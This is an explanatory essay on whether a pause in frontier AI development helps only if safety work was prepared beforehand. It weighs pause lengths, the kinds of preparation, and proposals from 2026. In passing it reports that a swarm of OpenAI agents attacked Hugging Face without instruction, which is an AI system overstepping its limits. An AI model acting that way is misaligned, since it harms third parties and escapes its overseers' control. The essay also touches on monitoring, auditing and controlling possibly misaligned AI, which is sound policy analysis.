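# Does a pause in AI development help only if safety work was prepared beforehand?

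## What is claimed, and what counts as a pause and as preparation

A pause in AI development is a temporary stop to the work that makes frontier AI more capable. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Existing systems can stay in use during a pause. People who propose a pause usually do so because they think capabilities are growing faster than safety research, the work that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm. Safety research includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model) and testing.

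Some people who take the danger seriously doubt that a pause would do much by itself. They claim that stopping frontier development makes the next system safer only if developers use the time to turn safety research into working safeguards. In their view, developers can do that only if much of the research, along with the people and tests it needs, exists before the pause begins.

### The strong form and the weak form

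The strong form of the claim is that a pause without enough preparation achieves almost nothing, while the weak form is only that preparation makes a pause more useful. The weak form is close to common sense, since a team with tested methods and trained staff should get more done in a year than a team with neither.

The weak form doesn't imply the strong one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the next frontier system would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe if its developers built it without pausing. A one-year pause with no preparation cuts this to 7%, and the same pause after two years of preparation cuts it to 3%. The weak form is then true, because preparation more than doubles the reduction in risk, from 3 percentage points to 7. But the strong form is false, because the unprepared pause still removes almost a third of the risk. The strong form would be true only if the risk stayed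 near 10% after an unprepared pause. This would mean, roughly, that researchers can't become productive before the pause ends, which needs separate evidence.

The strong form is a reason to delay a pause until the preparation is in place. The weak form is a reason to start preparing but not to delay a pause, so someone who accepts it can consistently want a pause tomorrow as well.

No one can judge the strong form of the claim without knowing how long the pause would last. It is plausible for a six-week pause, because hardly anyone could hire staff, run experiments and build the results into a new system in that time. It is much harder to believe for a ten-year pause, because researchers could prepare during the pause itself.

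"Decisive" preparation here means preparation large enough to change whether the next system is safe enough to build. In the example above, that depends on how much risk people will accept. If the limit is 5%, preparation is decisive, because the system passes at 3% and fails at 7%. If the limit is 1%, the system fails either way. Preparation can therefore be decisive even where the strong form is false. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is a different idea. It means a lead over rivals so large that its holder could dominate the world.

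### Why the question became practical in 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training the largest models for at least six months. Researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to do so, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a reference page. Three years later, staff at AI companies took up a related idea.

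In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that 1,386 of them have signed. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They also wrote that industry and government may need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for everyone to slow down together do not exist. Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools.

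The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the field closely, argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this was one of the letter's main strengths, because people who thought it too early to slow down could still sign. In an early count he quotes, the signatories made up about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though they included the chief scientists of several companies.

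Mowshowitz also states the weak form, that the more work people do in advance, the better their options become. He makes a stronger claim about coordination. He thinks that without groundwork, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to do it by much worse means. Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, likewise wrote in a comment published with the letter that the tools must exist "before we need them". Both are talking about whether a coordinated slowdown can happen at all, not how much safety research it would produce.

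In September one of the signatories, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, asked for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI progress had sped up since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on the day the essay appeared, Ben Berkowitz of Axios reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

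Amodei addresses preparation in his essay by asking what anyone would do with the extra time. He writes that there was no good answer in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment was therefore like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He would also spend the time on interpretability, testing and what he calls operational excellence, according to The Indian Express in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

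His verdict on 2023 sounds like the strong form, but he gives a different reason for it. On his account, researchers then lacked a model worth studying, and no stock of finished methods would have supplied one. His view of 2026 conflicts with the strong form, because he expects most of the benefit to come from research that people do in the time they gain. That is an untested estimate, since nobody has yet had the extra year or two.

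The proposals became more concrete on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for a law that would slow development, while Anthropic put off training its next model. Hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that developers show they have enough safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability, as People Matters reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who are critics, go much further with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A permanent ban is not a pause, and the claim about preparation doesn't apply to it in the same way, because nobody would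 be using the time to get the next system ready.

### Kinds of pause

Several things that people call a slowdown are not pauses. Pacing means slowing capability gains by rule without stopping them, and Amodei says explicitly that companies would keep training models under his plan. The mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes the plan in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), comparing the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first read Amodei as offering to slow to 50, then revised this to 85 after seeing the details, and he thinks only stopping the car would help.

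Holding back a finished model is not a pause either. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (ChinaTalk) distinguishes limits on what developers may use, such as computing power or AI systems that do AI research, from delays before public release. During a release delay, capabilities keep growing at the same rate inside the company. By this test, Anthropic did not pause when it suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls (Fortune, 2026).

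The effects of a real pause depend heavily on who stops. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), reported that AI's builders increasingly agree that progress may soon require a slowdown, and that slowing alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage. A developer that pauses alone and wants to stay in front can pause only for the length of its lead, the time by which it is ahead of its closest rival. A pause that binds everyone has no such limit. Debates often fail to distinguish these two kinds of pause. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei's worry about authoritarian states getting ahead seems to concern a pause by Anthropic or the United States alone. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties.

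Pauses also vary widely in length. Anthropic has delayed pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei speaks of gaining a year or two. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 sets no end date. It calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely, and strong public support for building it.

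That statement also illustrates a pause that ends on evidence. The 2023 letter named a minimum of six months, and a pause that ended at six months would do so regardless of what anyone had learned. Anthropic's delay combines the two approaches. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company has set a minimum but will extend it if progress on security disappoints by January. Poor preparation affects the two kinds of pause differently. A fixed pause can run out before unprepared researchers have produced anything usable, and the next system then goes ahead with little added protection. If a pause ends only on evidence, poor preparation makes it longer and more expensive, but the next system still has to meet the standard as long as the participants tolerate the delay.

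The last difference is whether safety research may continue. The claim about preparation assumes that it may, since otherwise preparation would have nothing to speed up. Amodei's proposed law includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which a developer could use a much more capable new model for safety work but not to build its successors, as Diario TI explains in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. In practice, it is hard to separate safety research from the work a pause is meant to stop. In September OpenAI paused both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models, and evaluation is part of safety research.

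### Kinds of preparation

Preparation comes in four kinds.

- Finished safety methods are techniques that researchers have already tested and engineers can apply at once. An example would be an interpretability tool that reliably detects deception in current models and is ready for use on the next one. In security, Anthropic trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, which makes their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) harder to steal, as UA.News reports.
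- Research capacity is the staff, computing power and tools to do new work quickly. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are to follow, including people who led capabilities work, according to Diario TI. Staff who change fields during a pause presumably spend some of it learning the new job. Staff who changed a year earlier would not.
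- Standards for resuming tell developers what they must show before they go on. People Matters reports that OpenAI wants shared thresholds of capability, using perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) alongside other tests. The first threshold would give priority to whether people can still monitor what a model does. Amodei also wants thresholds that a developer may not pass without matching gains in safety, but Diario TI notes that he proposes no actual values.
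- Means of checking that others have stopped include the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan. These are outside experts who work within a company with access like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors do. Anthropic has begun working with them. Mowshowitz says that the labs have so far given evaluators less than the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

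Finished methods and research capacity affect how much safety each month of a pause produces. Standards determine when the pause can end, and checking affects whether participants keep to it. People who doubt the value of an unprepared pause mostly worry about methods and capacity. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for the technical and governance tools to slow everyone down together, which is closer to standards and checking, so signing the letter doesn't commit anyone to the strong form of the claim.

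The kind of preparation that matters most also depends on the pause. A developer that stops alone for six weeks doesn't need to verify that anyone else has stopped, but it has almost no time to invent new safety methods, so it relies heavily on work that is already finished. In a worldwide pause with no end date, researchers could develop methods during the pause, but participants would need a working way to check on each other from the start, because one who suspected the others of cheating would have a reason to resume training.

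## The case that an unprepared pause buys little

The strong form of the claim depends on a pause giving little time. Few people have written the whole argument down in one place, but its steps are as follows.

1. Any pause that companies or governments manage to agree on will be short, and it may break down early.
2. Safety research has start-up costs, and some of its steps can't begin until others are complete.
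3. Developers who start unprepared will therefore have nothing usable when the pause ends.
4. A pause that ends with nothing usable returns everyone to the danger they faced before it.

The conclusion is that most of the benefit of a pause goes to those who prepared for it.

The weak form of the claim requires only that research takes time to start. The strong form requires every step of the argument, and short pauses and slow starts alone don't show that unprepared developers will have nothing usable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unprepared team needs five months to get started and a prepared team needs one. In a six-month pause, the unprepared team gets one useful month and the prepared team gets five. In a three-year pause, the unprepared team gets 31 and the prepared team gets 35. Preparation therefore gives five times as much useful time in the short pause, but only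 about an eighth more in the long one. The strong form holds only if getting started takes nearly the whole pause.

The argument also depends on the assumption that a pause has no important benefit apart from safety research, but some sceptics see a different benefit. A commenter under *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay against pausing, thought that a pause would be useful only to the extent that people used it to put governance in place, and that nobody could yet monitor an immediate pause, much less enforce one.

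### Why a short pause might achieve nothing

The usual example of a pause that is too short is the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. In *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander recounts that the organizers of a debate on pausing that year could not find anyone to argue for the six-month proposal. Most people thought that AI companies would need more than six months of preliminary work before training their next big model anyway, so the pause would have stopped very little, and everyone would have been roughly where they started when it ended.

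Alexander adds that a pause that produces no safeguards might leave people in more danger than before, because of what he calls compute overhang. Chips would keep improving during a pause on training, so when it ended, developers could train a much larger model at once, and capabilities would jump instead of rising gradually.

Future pauses might be just as short. In an online discussion of how a lab should prepare for one, a commenter called a pause "already a tremendous achievement" but expected it to be fragile and to last less than several years by default.

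In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, suspects that people who think about AI risk treat any nonzero force as unlimited, so a pause that can't last forever counts as "essentially zero time". She calls this a bad habit because real quantities are usually finite, though she allows that her diagnosis may be unfair. Her point also applies to safeguards. "Nothing usable" is an extreme outcome, and an unprepared pause that produced even a half-finished test would be worth something if the test reduced risk by catching some dangerous behaviour.

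Grace also questions the idea that the world has a fixed amount of "pausing credit" to use. In *AI pause the case for ASAP*, she argues that nobody can stop at the moment they decide it is important, because stopping takes time. People who wait until preparation is complete to ask for a pause could therefore get one much later than they intended. However, the delay also gives a developer that can see a pause coming months to prepare before it takes effect.

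### What it costs to redirect a lab

The most concrete account of the time and effort needed to start up comes from the discussion under *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, a post by an author whom the commenters call Eli. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) Eli's first requirement for a developer he could support is that it seriously prepare to pause. Its executives would say in most of their interviews that the industry may have to stop. The company would tell each new employee that it plans by default to pause one day, and that the value of their shares might then collapse. People with no shares in the company and enough technical knowledge to judge the evidence would decide whether to stop.

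These measures make the developer more likely to stop, but they do much less to determine what its researchers would do during a pause. One commenter argues that a pause will probably be limited in length, and that it is useful only if people make meaningful progress on technical safety or governance. The commenter therefore thinks the lab should be able to put more than 50% of its computing power into safety during a pause and move more than half of its capabilities researchers to worthwhile safety projects.

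The commenter thinks that suddenly raising safety's share of a lab's work from 2% to 50% would cause chaos and waste a great deal of effort. They think a lab nearing its criteria for pausing should raise that share above 10% before the pause and plan actively for it every day.

If a lab raised the share of its staff working on safety from 2% to 50% without changing its total headcount, there would be 24 newcomers for each experienced safety researcher. Starting from 10%, there would be four. The newcomers would need projects that somebody has thought through, tests that show whether a result is real, and software for running experiments, which differs from the software for one enormous training run. The commenter also worries that some capabilities staff would continue capabilities research without technically training a frontier model, or would leave for a start-up.

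The commenter gives two other reasons to shift early. Spending 10% on safety might be necessary even if no pause ever happens, and a lab with concrete plans is easier to believe when it says it will stop.

All of these figures, including the 2%, are one person's judgement rather than measurements of a particular lab. They also support the claim that an unprepared pause helps little better than the claim that it doesn't help at all, because a chaotic reorganization can waste a lot of effort without wasting all of it. Eli thought the suggestions were good but did not make them a condition of his support. He replied that the people running the lab would know far more about the situation than he would, and that some choices that look obvious from outside make no sense to those involved.

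Participants in the same discussion disagreed about whether a frontier lab is the right place for alignment work. One argued that the lab's researchers would be the best placed people in the world to make progress, because they have the expertise and a few months' head start with the most capable models. Another replied that a frontier lab has a culture of building ever larger models, and has deals ready that would make its people rich and powerful if they kept going. This participant thought such a lab would find it very hard both to help bring about a pause and then to switch smoothly to alignment, so many of its staff should instead join organizations better suited to the work. If that is right, preparing the labs matters less than preparing other institutions to take on researchers, including the new ones whom supporters of a pause expect it to attract.

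### Work that more people can't speed up

Some delays arise because researchers have to do certain steps in order, and extra staff help little with those. Eli gives the example of finding out why most AI models answer "octopus" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word. Nobody has a general theory of training that explains this. Researchers would first have to find the stage of training at which the answer appears, then rerun training from that point with variations to see which ones change the answer.

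Eli wants to repeat this for many behaviours, including willingness to lie and resistance to shutdown, until researchers can predict a model's behaviour from its training. Teams could study many behaviours in parallel, but for each behaviour they need the result of one stage before they can design the next.

One simple part of the preparation for this work is keeping checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at various points during training. The experiments start from these copies, so a developer that hasn't kept them may need to repeat pretraining first. Eli also guesses, without much confidence, that researchers could learn most of what they want to know from models at about the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. He puts the cost at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If he is right, researchers could do much of this work before any pause, on models well behind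 the frontier.

Other protections may take longer still. Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in *We’re Not Ready* (2023) that information security strong enough for dangerous models could take years to build up. Alignment, he wrote, would need scientific breakthroughs that nobody could put a date on, and even decades of effort might or might not be enough. (He is married to the president of Anthropic and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

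Security matters in his account because a stolen model that was fairly harmless when it leaked could become dangerous later. If its weights spread widely, people can keep improving it with methods cheaper than another training run on the original scale. A lab that begins serious security work on the first day of a six-month pause probably won't finish before the pause ends, so the strong form of the claim looks right for this kind of protection.

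### Being unready as a reason to pause

Karnofsky nevertheless concluded that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. He imagined a global pause, backed by regulation, on general improvements to AI capabilities, building more hardware for large training runs, and developing new algorithms that would significantly improve those capabilities. The pause would end once it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe. Another would follow before developers went beyond that point, and he thought this sequence could plausibly last for decades.

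So being unprepared can count against a short pause but in favour of a long one. Suppose that adequate protections take five years to build and that, without a pause, a system dangerous enough to need them arrives in two. A six-month pause would only shorten the time the system exists without protections from three years to two and a half. It would take a three-year pause to have the protections ready when the system arrives.

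Waiting to pause until the preparation is complete doesn't solve the problem either, because the dangerous system arrives three years before the protections do. Anyone who wants to delay a pause for this reason has to believe that preparation can catch up with capabilities while both continue. Karnofsky did not believe this in 2023. He saw a more than 10% chance that transformative AI (AI that changes the world profoundly) would arrive within a few years, and he thought sufficient protections could not realistically be ready in time if it did. Dai makes a similar argument in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, where he criticizes early AI safety researchers for saying too little about the possibility that they could not solve alignment in time without a long pause. He also thinks some other AI risks probably need a pause of several decades.

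Karnofsky is closer to the sceptics on what he calls partial pauses. A temporary ban on large training runs might leave developers free to improve algorithms and build more chips. If the ban then ended, or someone found a way round it, progress could be extraordinarily fast and the international race more intense than before. The ban might also end because people felt its supporters had raised a false alarm.

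He thought a US law against training runs larger than current ones would probably be good if it was meant to last until there was a convincing scientific way to limit the risks, even if enforcement was weak at first. He thought an executive order would be bad if the next president would probably overturn it, enforcement was patchy, and it had no effect on hardware or algorithms. He had low confidence in both judgements. The protections would not exist at the start of the pause in either case, so he distinguishes the two mostly by whether the pause would last and how seriously others would take it.

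Karnofsky focused on conditional pauses, which companies agree to in advance and begin when tests show that a model has reached a specified level of danger. People who thought the danger was remote or exaggerated could support these too. He thought the most valuable step was getting people to agree that a pause requires preparation, since they could revise the exact conditions later.

### Whether a pause after GPT-4 would have helped

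Tom Davidson, who studies risks from advanced AI at the research organization Forethought, believes that pausing shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful. He said this in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026).

A participant who wanted a pause as soon as possible began the exchange by arguing that the development of advanced AI offers many chances to improve the long-term future, including in the early stages, and that the world gives those chances up by not pausing. Davidson answered that a pause would do more good, plausibly ten times more, once AI systems could help substantially with the work. The participant then asked why there could be only one pause, arguing that an early one could build the infrastructure and precedent for another. Researchers could also use the early pause to make the next AI systems better aligned and more helpful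 in the fields that matter, so that a later pause achieved more. But the participant conceded that if the world had the willpower for only one short pause, the best time for it was unclear.

Davidson said that he normally thinks of pausing as a limited resource. It might be limited because less responsible developers may catch up during a pause, and because a delay could harm people alive today if advanced AI would lengthen their lives. He accepted that a pause now might make a later one more likely, but said it could also make a later one less likely if people saw that nothing concretely useful had come of it. He gave GPT-4 as an example.

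If he is right that an unproductive pause uses up public patience, the world would come out of it facing the same danger and also less able to pause again. The participant's reply answers this worry only if the first pause produces a visible result, even if that is only a working system of inspections.

Davidson doesn't say what researchers would have tried after GPT-4 or why it would have failed. Karnofsky, by contrast, wrote in 2023 that people could already learn a huge amount about alignment by studying the best systems then available. Eli similarly guesses that studying GPT-4-level models could teach researchers most of what they need to know about training. Davidson could still be right about a six-month pause, because researchers might need longer than that to learn what they could from the models. But if Karnofsky and Eli are right, it is hard to see how several years of study would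 have produced almost nothing.

The remark also supports preparation less than it first appears to. Davidson prefers a later pause because AI systems will by then be able to help with the research. If they were too weak to help in 2023, two more years of human preparation beforehand would not have made them stronger. On this view, the remedy is to pause later rather than to prepare more.

In 2022, people had already given Grace a more general version of this argument as a reason for not slowing AI down. They said that if safety work done ahead of time is of very little use, delay might be harmless but would gain little. Anyone who accepts this should also expect little from preparing before a pause, at least from finished safety methods, because developing them is safety work done ahead of time. Training staff or writing standards for resuming would still make sense.

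### Management against length

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, thinks the length of a pause matters less than who runs it. If a government ordered a pause late in AI development, he would rather have one year with Buck Shlegeris in charge than three years under the average head of an AI lab. Shlegeris leads Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned.

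Kwa's argument depends on his view that AI systems will do most of the safety research by then. The main limits on its speed would be how capable a system managers could trust and how well people understood its findings. In his hypothetical example, one system speeds up research tenfold at a 0.2% annual risk of existential catastrophe, a stronger one twentyfold at 1%, and a third fortyfold at 5%. A manager who chooses the third system over the first gets four times as much research at 25 times the risk.

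Good managers would choose the right level of risk and interpret ambiguous evidence about a system's safety. They would also look for ways to make the systems faster without making them more dangerous, such as training them on alignment-specific data. As the research produced better safeguards, they would gradually let more capable systems take part, under close monitoring. They would have to prevent theft throughout, because a rogue actor with stolen advances could force the pause to end.

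Kwa expects progress to be more than ten times faster under good management than under bad, while making a pause ten times longer would take immense political will. For his comparison to hold, Shlegeris would only have to get a little over three times as much done per year as the average lab head. But both multiples are guesses, and no one has yet run a pause of this kind.

One reader rejected the comparison. If a pause of fixed length begins only when AI is powerful enough to help with alignment, this reader expects everyone to die as soon as it ends. On that view, a three-year pause is worth three times as much as a one-year pause because people live through three years instead of one, and how well the pause is managed hardly matters. Kwa lists several ways he could be wrong. Only humans might be able to do safety research properly, because its results are hard to verify. The world might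 also be able to pause early with little downside, or to pause indefinitely with ease once everyone realizes that AI is about to become dangerous.

The argument from start-up costs tends to leave out management, which may be easier to prepare than other parts of a pause. Karnofsky estimates that building strong security takes years, whereas a government could choose in advance who would run a pause and what rules they would follow. Kwa notes that extra time gives managers longer to understand the situation, but his point applies to pauses of any length, since poor managers can waste a long pause too.

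### Which steps hold for every pause

Every pause loses some time to getting started, but this matters less as the pause gets longer. The need to do some research steps in order remains a constraint for longer. A three-year pause is too short for a step that takes four years, however many people work on it, and if alignment needs a breakthrough whose timing nobody can predict, no length is certain to be enough. Preparation helps only with the steps that researchers can complete beforehand.

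The return to the same danger happens mainly with pauses that end on a set date. A pause whose end depends on evidence, like Karnofsky's, can still fail if a participant leaves or a new government repeals the law.

The strong form therefore depends most on the expectation that pauses will be short and fragile. That prediction about politics and competition is much more reliable for some pauses than for others. The argument applies almost fully to a company that stops alone, but much less to an international agreement with inspections and no end date. Even with such an agreement, nobody can know at the start whether it will hold, so the participants have good reason to begin with work that would still be useful if the pause collapsed after six months.

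## The reply that the research can be done during the pause

People who want a pause soon often answer that researchers don't need to finish anything beforehand, because the pause would give them time to do the work. Companies could also move the staff and computing power they had been using to build stronger systems to safety research.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, set out the basic logic in 2026, in the tenth essay of a series on how to solve the alignment problem. He writes that safety progress takes time, and that developers fail if at any stage they don't have enough time to make sure their next systems won't destroy humanity. He hopes AI systems will do much of the alignment research, since human researchers are scarce and slow, but it would still matter how long those systems had. He thinks opponents of slowing down often don't address the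 need for time. In his view, someone who admits that humanity might survive only if developers slow down a lot, but still opposes slowing down, is in effect planning to die if that turns out to be true.

This logic doesn't depend on preparation, but it doesn't show how much safety a year of pause would produce. Carlsmith estimates how much would be enough to justify the delay. During a delay, people go on dying, and civilization stays exposed to dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics that safe superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might reduce. He assumes that about 0.75% of people die each year and that the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI is about 0.1%. On these figures, another year of delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks researchers could quite easily achieve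 this for some years, though maybe not for decades.

An unprepared pause might meet that low threshold even if researchers wasted much of the first year. To reject such a pause on Carlsmith's terms, a sceptic has to show that unprepared research would lower the risk by less than about a percentage point a year, which is a much stronger claim than that it would be slow. But his calculation assumes an idealized pause that binds everyone, ends when it should and has no side effects. Real pauses have other drawbacks, so they would have to achieve more to be worthwhile.

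Carlsmith also expects extra alignment research to be most valuable in the first few years, because researchers would do the easiest useful work first. The argument that research takes time to get going implies that the first months are the least productive. Both could be true of the same pause if a team wasted its first four months but still got its best results within two years.

### What the time would be for

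In an appendix, Carlsmith considers what people would do during a pause. His main answer is alignment research, but he thinks it matters a great deal who does it. If the alignment problem is hard and only humans work on it, they will probably need a very long pause. AI systems could do the work faster, but only if the rules of the pause let researchers use capable enough models and enough computing power to run them. Badly written rules could therefore prevent the research that the pause was supposed to make time for.

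Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that even today's geniuses aren't clever enough to solve alignment, would use a pause to make people more intelligent. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changes to biological brains. Scientists would first have to develop the methods and create the enhanced people, who would then have to do the alignment research at the speed of human thought. Another route is whole brain emulation, running a faithful copy of a human brain on a computer. Carlsmith thinks this is still quite far away, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so a huge increase in staff might speed it up a lot.

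Neither two years of preparation nor a two-year pause would make much difference to a project that takes decades. Carlsmith prefers alignment research partly for this reason. He doubts that governments could keep up a pause for several decades, because some countries would leave and others would secretly keep developing AI.

He also thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause in which researchers make as much progress as they can before the race resumes. He would prefer something like a responsible scaling policy, under which a company may build a more capable model only once it has the safeguards for it. The rule would apply again at each new level, and developers could continue whenever they met the standard. This resembles Karnofsky's sequence of pauses. It also makes the lack of preparation less serious, because what researchers learn and build during the first pause prepares them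 for the second.

### Where the researchers would come from

Some supporters expect a pause to bring new people into safety research as well as give existing researchers more time. In the discussion under *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, one commenter predicted that a multi-year pause would lead an enormous number of people to work on making AI systems safer. They would do so partly for money, since nobody could build or sell a stronger system until it was safe. The commenter also expected many other organizations to get access to the most capable models quickly, so the labs would not have to do all the research themselves.

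The commenter who wanted labs to prepare in detail, and who expected any pause to be short, replied that a pause would also be much more chaotic than this. They asked how everyone could get the latest models and be allowed to use them for safety research but not capability research, and how anyone would make money from safer systems during the pause. They thought a company might survive a multi-year pause only if it was willing to lay off three quarters of its staff and make money by running open-source models for customers.

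The financial incentive to do safety research during a pause depends on how the pause ends. If it ends on a fixed date, a company that wants to sell its next system only has to wait. If it ends when developers can show that they meet a standard, someone has to do the research first. Even then, most of the profit from the next system goes to the developer that owns it, while each developer would prefer its rivals to pay for research that all of them can use. So a pause that ends on evidence gives companies a financial reason to do the research, but probably a weaker one than the first commenter suggests, unless governments pay for the work or require it.

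Not everyone a pause frees up would go into safety research, either. Holly Elmore runs Pause AI US, which campaigns for a global, indefinite pause on frontier development that would let safety research continue. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, recorded before GPT-5 existed, she rejects the idea that progress would build up during a pause and then burst out. She argues partly that machine-learning engineers would take other jobs and perhaps not come back, and that AI companies might lose much of their funding. This is a good answer to the worry about a burst of progress. But those engineers and that money would then not be available for safety research, so supporters can't fully count on a pause both to prevent a burst and to free up people and money for safety.

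The length of a pause also matters, because newcomers need time to become useful. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, since frontier development needs so many specialized chips. He is much less sure about longer periods, because algorithms would keep improving and are harder to monitor than chips. On the political side, Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that an indefinite pause may be among the ideas that seem absurd now but could become mainstream as advanced AI gets closer. If Carlsmith is right about the few years, there would be time to train people who already know machine learning, but not to raise a new generation of researchers.

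### Telling safety research from capability research

A pause can produce safety research only if the rules allow it, and regulators may find it hard to allow safety research without also allowing capability research. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose gave the example of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, which turned models that were hard to control into helpful assistants. She acknowledged that such methods might also count as advances in capability, and took this as evidence that the two kinds of work are almost inseparable. She wrote that it might be impossible for alignment research to flourish while capability research was on hold.

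In her interview, Elmore draws the opposite conclusion. The host asks what the point of a pause would be if regulators couldn't distinguish safety research from capabilities research and so stopped both. She answers that if the two are really that hard to separate, people should consider doing neither, perhaps until someone finds a principled distinction. She doesn't trust the companies to decide better than regulators would, even if the companies know more about the technology. Carlsmith notes that someone sufficiently afraid of accidental breakthroughs could also oppose traditional alignment research during a pause.

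Elmore's answer is consistent, but with it she gives up the claim that a pause produces safety research, at least research of the mixed kind. The pause would then have to be worth having for other reasons. People who want the research need a rule that works even if nobody can say exactly which projects are about safety.

### Rules that could turn a pause into research

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, included such a rule in *How to pace the US frontier*, which it published in August 2026, shortly after *Pacing the Frontier*. The group sets out four options for the US government. Its staff describe the proposals as tentative, the product of about a week's work.

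1. The government orders a temporary stop to all improvement of frontier models, including models that companies use only internally.
2. It sets a minimum share of computing power that companies must use to serve customers, for example 70%, and a minimum share for published safety research, for example 25%.
3. It limits which models companies may use to automate AI research. The suggested rule allows only models that finished training at least some months earlier, perhaps nine.
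4. It sets a maximum level of risk, and independent assessors with access like an employee's judge whether each company stays below it. The example is a 1% existential risk per month.

The group would start with the simplest option, then move to either the second or the third, which work better but are harder to run. If catastrophic capabilities still seemed far enough away, it would go straight to one of those two.

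The full stop is meant to last only until the government can put rules in place under which training may resume. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use their computing power only to serve customers with existing models, and to leave any other chips idle. Companies could still find ways to run their existing models more efficiently, and could produce training data for later use, but they couldn't train a frontier model.

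This simple form of the stop also leaves the companies no computing power for safety experiments. The AI Futures Project would like to include a share for safety but says this is more complicated, because someone would have to distinguish safety research from capability research. So the pause that a government could impose most quickly would also let the labs do the least safety research. Researchers could still think, write and study results they already had.

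The second option is meant to use the pause for safety research. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips. It would use at least 70,000 to serve customers, which keeps its revenue coming in, and at least 25,000 for safety research that it publishes. It could also meet the safety share by donating computing power to independent safety non-profits. That leaves at most 5,000 chips for work on capabilities. The company would have to promise not to train on its customers' data or buy data that other companies had generated with AI, since it could otherwise use its customers to help build the next model. Auditors inside the company would check how the chips were used.

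The auditors would mainly check that the company had published its results and code, so they would not have to decide whether each experiment was really about safety. A company that secretly used its safety chips for capability research would gain little, because it would pay for all the computing power and then have to give the results to its competitors. Outsiders who read the published work could also spot the worst violations.

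Requiring a company to publish more makes the rule easier to enforce, but may make the research less relevant. A company that must publish its code won't want to use its best algorithms in safety experiments, because competitors would learn them. It might then test its safeguards on older or simplified systems, and nobody could be sure the safeguards would work on the real ones.

The AI Futures Project proposes to find the right balance by trial and error. The minimum for safety would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would publish all results by default, and all code except what was exempted in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for permission to withhold more in particular cases. The auditors, who could see the full records, would make sure that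 any progress on capabilities was still made public. Once the arrangement was producing safety progress without too much capability progress, the government would raise the minimum to about 25%.

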